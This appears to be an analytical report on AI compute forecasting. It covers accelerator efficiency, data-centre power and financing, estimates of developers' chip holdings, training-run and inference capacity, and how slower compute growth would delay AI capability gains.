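|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,700 W | 588,000 | 0.59 million | 0.59 million |
| GB300 | 3,060 W | 327,000 | 0.83 million | 0.83 million |
| Rubin | 3,500 W | 286,000 | 1.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Rubin with power management | 2,500 W | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 3.5 million |

Real sites are in the same range. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's gigawatt-scale campus in Abilene, Texas, to reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents in November 2026.

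According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Those rates are 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown about 43% a year. That is close to the 40% trend for leading chips, though the site with the most computing capacity isn't always the one with the most power capacity.

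In 2024 experts told Epoch AI that data centres use 40% to 50% of their rated power capacity on average, and a Virginia utility, Dominion, put the share at 60%. These figures cover all data centres, and AI sites probably use a larger share. A forecast that starts from annual electricity consumption in terawatt-hours has to adjust for the unused capacity, while one that starts from grid connections doesn't, because a connection has to cover peak demand.

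### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

The same 2024 study asked whether the computation in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B. It estimated a separate ceiling for each thing that might run out:

| Possible limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
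| Electricity, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, linked sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electricity would be the first limit and chip production the second.

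For electricity, it began with the 27 megawatts that Llama's 16,000 H100s needed. By 2030 it expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit training to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. A run 5,000 times as large would therefore need only about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. It projected that US data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 30 of the 90 for AI. One company might control a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for a single run, which gives 8 gigawatts.

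The data limit is the least certain. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times the largest known training set, and that images, video and audio might triple the supply. Synthetic data could raise it much further, but the study did not include it.

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, because its layers have to run in order and each batch of training data has to wait for the previous one. On A100s, passing a batch forwards and backwards through one layer took at least 110 microseconds, no matter how many chips shared the work. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size a run can't finish within nine months. Bigger batches help only up to a point. Denser chips would hardly help, because the delays come from starting each operation and passing results between chips.

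Two years later, the electricity estimates look too low. The study projected that AI data centres in North America would grow by about 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which implies 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's chip count implies about 20 gigawatts worldwide by January 2026, and most of the large sites it tracks are in the US. The study also projected campuses of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and the first gigawatt-scale sites are already running. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months from about one gigawatt now, it will pass five gigawatts in late 2028.

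The chip estimates have been more accurate. The study projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and performance per chip by 44%, so the computing power produced each year would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the actual rate since 2024 at 2.5-fold. The central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for one run implies a world stock of nearly 400 million, because the study assumed a single run could use about 26% of all chips. If the stock is about 41 million at the end of 2026, it needs to grow only 1.75-fold a year to reach that level by the end of 2030.

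### Spending and power from 2027 to 2030

To compare limits on money and electricity, a forecaster needs the cost of a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the data centres planned for Anthropic in detail. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for just over a gigawatt of TPU systems. They lent another $15.2 billion to build sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The total is about $45 billion per gigawatt of equipment, or $38 billion per gigawatt of site power. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has put the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information.

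The next table extends current trends using a rounded cost of $40 billion per gigawatt. It starts from 20 gigawatts in January 2026 and assumes that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 40% a year, so power use grows 1.8-fold a year.

| Year | AI power at year end | Added during the year | Cost of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 36 GW | 16 GW | $0.6 trillion |
| 2027 | 64 GW | 28 GW | $1.1 trillion |
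| 2028 | 114 GW | 50 GW | $2.0 trillion |
| 2029 | 203 GW | 90 GW | $3.6 trillion |
| 2030 | 363 GW | 160 GW | $6.4 trillion |

The early rows are plausible. The figure for 2027 is almost the same as Dean's 62 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year already. The last two rows would need more investment than any industry has ever attracted. McKinsey projects 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030, at a cost approaching $7 trillion over the period, according to The Information. The trend in the table would pass 156 gigawatts in mid-2029.

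Researchers disagree about when growth in training compute will slow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment, hardware and energy can all stay on trend until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might not. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029. In a joint white paper, Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The middle of that range is above the 6 gigawatts in the 2024 study, partly because Epoch AI and EPRI expect training runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year.

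### When financing is the limit

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its $50 billion plan in November 2025, but investors still lent nearly $50 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leading developers in the near term.

However, the loans relied on help from suppliers. Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt for TPUs if Anthropic stops paying, and Google backs the rent on the buildings. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. Over a five-year lease, the same equal yearly payments would buy about 7% less hardware at the higher rate. Expensive credit alone therefore wouldn't slow growth much, but a shortage of willing lenders would.

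Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028. At the same level of support, Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion, 30 times what it earned from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year. Lenders might accept less support once Anthropic has a record of paying, but a downturn would put its ability to keep paying in doubt.

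The largest cloud companies are also running out of spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or raise new capital to keep building. The Information already describes capital as the main bottleneck, but it was introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, which have more trouble borrowing.

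### When the grid is the limit

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI put the cost of a gas power plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. That is 2% to 6% of the roughly $40,000 per kilowatt that a data centre and its chips cost.

Time is the bigger problem. A developer can build an AI data centre in less than two years, and a gas or solar plant in about the same time. But in 2024, new power plants in the US waited around five years for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two. The grid therefore becomes the limit when developers can get chips sooner than grid connections.

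If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, hardware that sits idle for a year loses a third of its replacement value. For a gigawatt of Anthropic's TPUs, that is about $11 billion, while building a gas plant for the site would cost about $1 billion. Companies will therefore pay a lot to avoid the queue for grid power, so a forecast that treats utilities' growth plans as the only limit will probably be too low, as the 2024 study was. On-site plants still need permits and fuel, and the head of the utility NextEra has said that gas pipelines could be an obstacle.

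When a site's grid connection is fixed, its peak compute depends on the energy efficiency of its accelerators, not their compute density. Replacing GB300s with Rubins at a one-gigawatt site would raise peak compute 1.4-fold in 16-bit arithmetic and about threefold in 8-bit, before any gain from power management.

Efficiency is worth more than density even when money is the limit, because a data centre's cost depends mainly on its power capacity. A GB300 costs about $42,000. Over five years at full power, it would use about $12,000 of electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in the 2024 study. Its share of the building would be about $14,000 if the building serves two generations of chips, which brings the total to about $68,000. Halving the chip's total power draw would save about $13,000 of this. Doubling its compute density would cut the cost of its components by about 7%,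 which would save the buyer less than $3,000 even if NVIDIA lowered its price by the same percentage.

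## From total capacity to training runs and inference

The world's stock of accelerators limits how large a training run can be and how much text AI models can generate, but no company has more than a fraction of that stock. To estimate the compute available for one model, a forecaster also needs to know who uses the chips and how much chip time goes to research, final training runs and serving customers.

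### The size of a training run

**training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

One million H100s have a combined dense 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, which is typical of well-optimised training, they deliver 3.96 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A 90-day training run lasts 7.8 million seconds, so it would use about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 80 times as much as was used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

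That result is for actual H100s. Epoch AI converts newer chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit rates, so 113,000 Rubins also count as a million H100-equivalents. In 16-bit arithmetic, those Rubins are 46% as fast as a million H100s, so the same run on them would come to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The number of chips is much harder to determine than the other terms in the formula. The table keeps the 40% and the 90 days and applies them to OpenAI's position at the end of 2025. The last row uses the share of research compute that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes for final training in one of its calculations.

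| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips running worldwide | 16 million | 4.9 × 10²⁸ |
| All of OpenAI's | 1.74 million | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| The half that OpenAI uses for research and training | 0.87 million | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| A tenth of that half | 87,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 180. The one-tenth share is an average over time, so a company could use the same tenth of a year's research compute by putting 40% of its research chips on one run for 90 days. That run would be four times as large as the one in the last row.

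Assuming that OpenAI had December's chips for the whole year would overstate its computing power for 2025. That power more than quadrupled during the year, so if it grew at a steady rate, it averaged only about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. If half of that went to research, and a tenth of the research share went to final training, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2025 added up to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

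### Who uses the chips

The estimates for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), which counts the chips that five leading developers use, including rented ones.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
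| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time, and it did so in units of power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the researchers turned those figures into chips:

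1. They assume that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that NVIDIA had been selling about a quarter earlier. By the end of 2025 that meant roughly 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell.
2. They take the power of a whole server per chip, 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200, and add about 14% for other computing equipment. That gives 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
3. They count a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, by its 8-bit rate.

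On average, 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell together draw 4,240 watts and provide as much compute as 4.01 H100s, or about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The full model also includes some older A100s and draws many random values for the uncertain inputs, and its median estimate is 1.74 million.

The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover. Epoch AI thinks it is 90% likely that they cover only computing equipment. If they cover whole sites, the true number of chips is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. An independent calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which supports the equipment-only reading. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

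The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence, because the 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. That figure gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for NVIDIA's. Raising the assumed share of Amazon's Trainium2 in Anthropic's power capacity from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

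Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that 16 million were running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two. The five developers therefore used 38% or 51% of the running stock, and OpenAI alone used 11% or 15%. The lower estimate of the stock may be better, because the May article assumed that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI's totals for January and March imply about 16 million. If companies had sold 16 million, only 12 or 13 million would be running even with a one-quarter delay.

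The world's other AI chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open models, and image and video generators, among other things. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

A leading developer's computing power can therefore grow faster than the world's total for a while, as the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. In an example from Epoch AI's May article, two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They double their share in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within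 five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply, so a forecast that extends their recent growth into the 2030s will be too high unless the whole industry speeds up.

### Kaplan's disclosure

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as pretraining on text.

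At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips Anthropic had in December 2025 could do 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days and 3.7 × 10²⁷, or 37 times as many, in 90 days. A forecaster who assumed that each training run used all of this capacity for 90 days would have overestimated the training compute of most Anthropic models by at least that factor.

Spending gives a similar picture. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Ten runs of that size would have cost about 15% of the total, so experiments and other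 development work probably used most of the research compute. Epoch AI found the same pattern at OpenAI in 2024.

So Kaplan's statement is no reason to doubt the estimates of capacity. The weakest step is the last one, from a developer's chips to a single model, because outsiders have very little data for it. Vladimir Nesov's revision of his own estimate, in the LessWrong thread, shows how errors arise in this step. He had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in eight-bit arithmetic, on chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s. He now thinks the equivalent of 25,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic is more likely. Half as many chips at half the speed would do a quarter of the operations, or about 0.75 × 10²⁶. Both estimates fit a run of about 88 days at 40% utilisation, so he could not have used the formula to determine which was right.

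Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that the company's next large model, whose pretraining it has postponed until January 2027, will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷. The chips Anthropic had in December 2025 could do that in just over five weeks. Capacity is therefore still useful as an upper limit, since it shows that Anthropic could make its training runs more than ten times larger without buying more chips.

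The disclosure also affects rules based on training compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US framework used a threshold of 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed such thresholds by 2028. Most of this year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, would have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶. If outsiders usually overestimate training compute, forecasts based on their estimates will count too many models above the threshold.

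### How many tokens the world's chips could serve

Inference has no fixed end as a training run does, so it is most naturally measured in tokens per second. In 2026 Epoch AI scaled up its example of a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6 to all of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. At the end of 2025 there were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation assumes that every user gets at least 35 tokens per second and that the model uses a form of multi-token prediction. This triples generation speed when memory is the limit, but raises total throughput only 1.6- to 2-fold because it doesn't speed up prompt processing.

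The 1.9 million GB200s would fill about 26,000 racks. At the corrected rate of 400,000 tokens per second per rack with 8,000-token prompts, they would generate 10.6 billion tokens per second, and the GB300s would bring the total to 20 billion. With 128,000-token prompts, which are closer to what coding agents send, the total would fall to 500 million.

Epoch AI compared this supply with several rough indicators of demand:

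| Indicator | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Google's own traffic | 130 million |
| All providers together | 570 million |
| Software engineers, if all daily AI users matched Meta's or Apple's usage | 200 million to 4 billion |

Google reported 1.2 billion tokens per second, which presumably includes prompts, and Epoch AI assumed eight prompt tokens for every output token. The second row is based on the same ratio and the research firm Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter.

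The third row starts from about 30 million software engineers, of whom 47% use AI daily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which is about a million output tokens per person per day if prompts are 25 times as long as answers. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's price. Because $300 is a limit, this figure probably overstates what even Apple's engineers use.

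Supply was far above all of these figures with short prompts, but the highest estimate for engineers was eight times the supply with the longest prompts. Epoch AI found that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while Google's traffic and the worldwide total were each growing about tenfold. At those rates, the total for all providers, starting at 570 million tokens, would overtake the short-prompt supply, starting at 20 billion, in early 2029. The highest estimate for engineers would overtake it in mid-2027.

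Those dates assume that demand consists of requests to a model of Kimi K2.6's size, but much of Google's traffic probably goes to smaller models. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6, which would reduce the supply of tokens from the best models. If developers set aside half the chips for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, every supply figure halves. On the other hand, the formulas count every prompt token as new work, while coding agents can reuse most of their history from a cache. Epoch AI's later inference index also shows capacity for agents growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold in this calculation.

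Demand also depends on price. If it outgrows supply, the price of tokens from large models should rise, and some users will switch to smaller ones. There were signs of this by May 2026, when GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year and Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours. Epoch AI expects ordinary users to lose little, because small models can match what the largest ones could do a year or so earlier.

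### What a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities. They used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a software task, in human working time, an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute (*C*) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (*A*). Algorithms improve through experiments, which use experimental compute (*E*):

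**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing at *λ/β* times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, it follows that:

**growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute**

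The factor *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.45, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ/β* at OpenAI. The product is 0.89, so the time horizon should grow almost as fast as research compute, as it did at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen.

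The formula works only if *γ* stays constant. The paper tests this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single value of *γ* explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute, though the gains leveled off slightly for the largest models. The paper acknowledges that two families are not much evidence.

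For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards that milestone falls in the slow period. When they let *γ* decline with scale, as the levelling-off suggests it might, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

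### Whether algorithms need more compute

The delays follow from the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. Since *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, an error in this assumption could matter more than any error in the compute forecast.

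An appendix adds human researchers to the model. By a rough calculation, halving the growth of compute would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that assumes a research staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and AI systems now do part of the research. With compute growing threefold a year, the formula in the appendix gives a slowdown of 41% if research labour grows 1.6-fold a year and 31% if AI makes it grow fourfold. The delays would be shorter, though still substantial.

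Labour and compute are also hard to separate in practice. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress 1.46-fold, and doubling both doubles it. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. AI-driven research also needs chips, and took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

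Some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs, which would make progress depend more on compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that stopped enlarging its runs would miss part of such gains. He expects the effect to be small because of how he thinks companies measure their progress.

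Past progress has been less steady than the model requires. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Kaplan's data show how much those methods can add without better pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137.

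Whitfill and colleagues measure all research compute, and Anthropic's has grown very quickly, so Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations doesn't refute them. But it does bear on their assumption that final training keeps a constant share of that compute. They show that the formula also holds without constant shares if the split between experiments and training matches the returns to each. If only a tenth goes to final training, the split is far from that balance, and the forecast depends on compute for experiments and final training growing at the same rate. If final runs have grown more slowly than experiments, the model would predict slower growth in the time horizon than the headline formula does. Checking whether they have would take figures for several years of final runs, which developers rarely publish.
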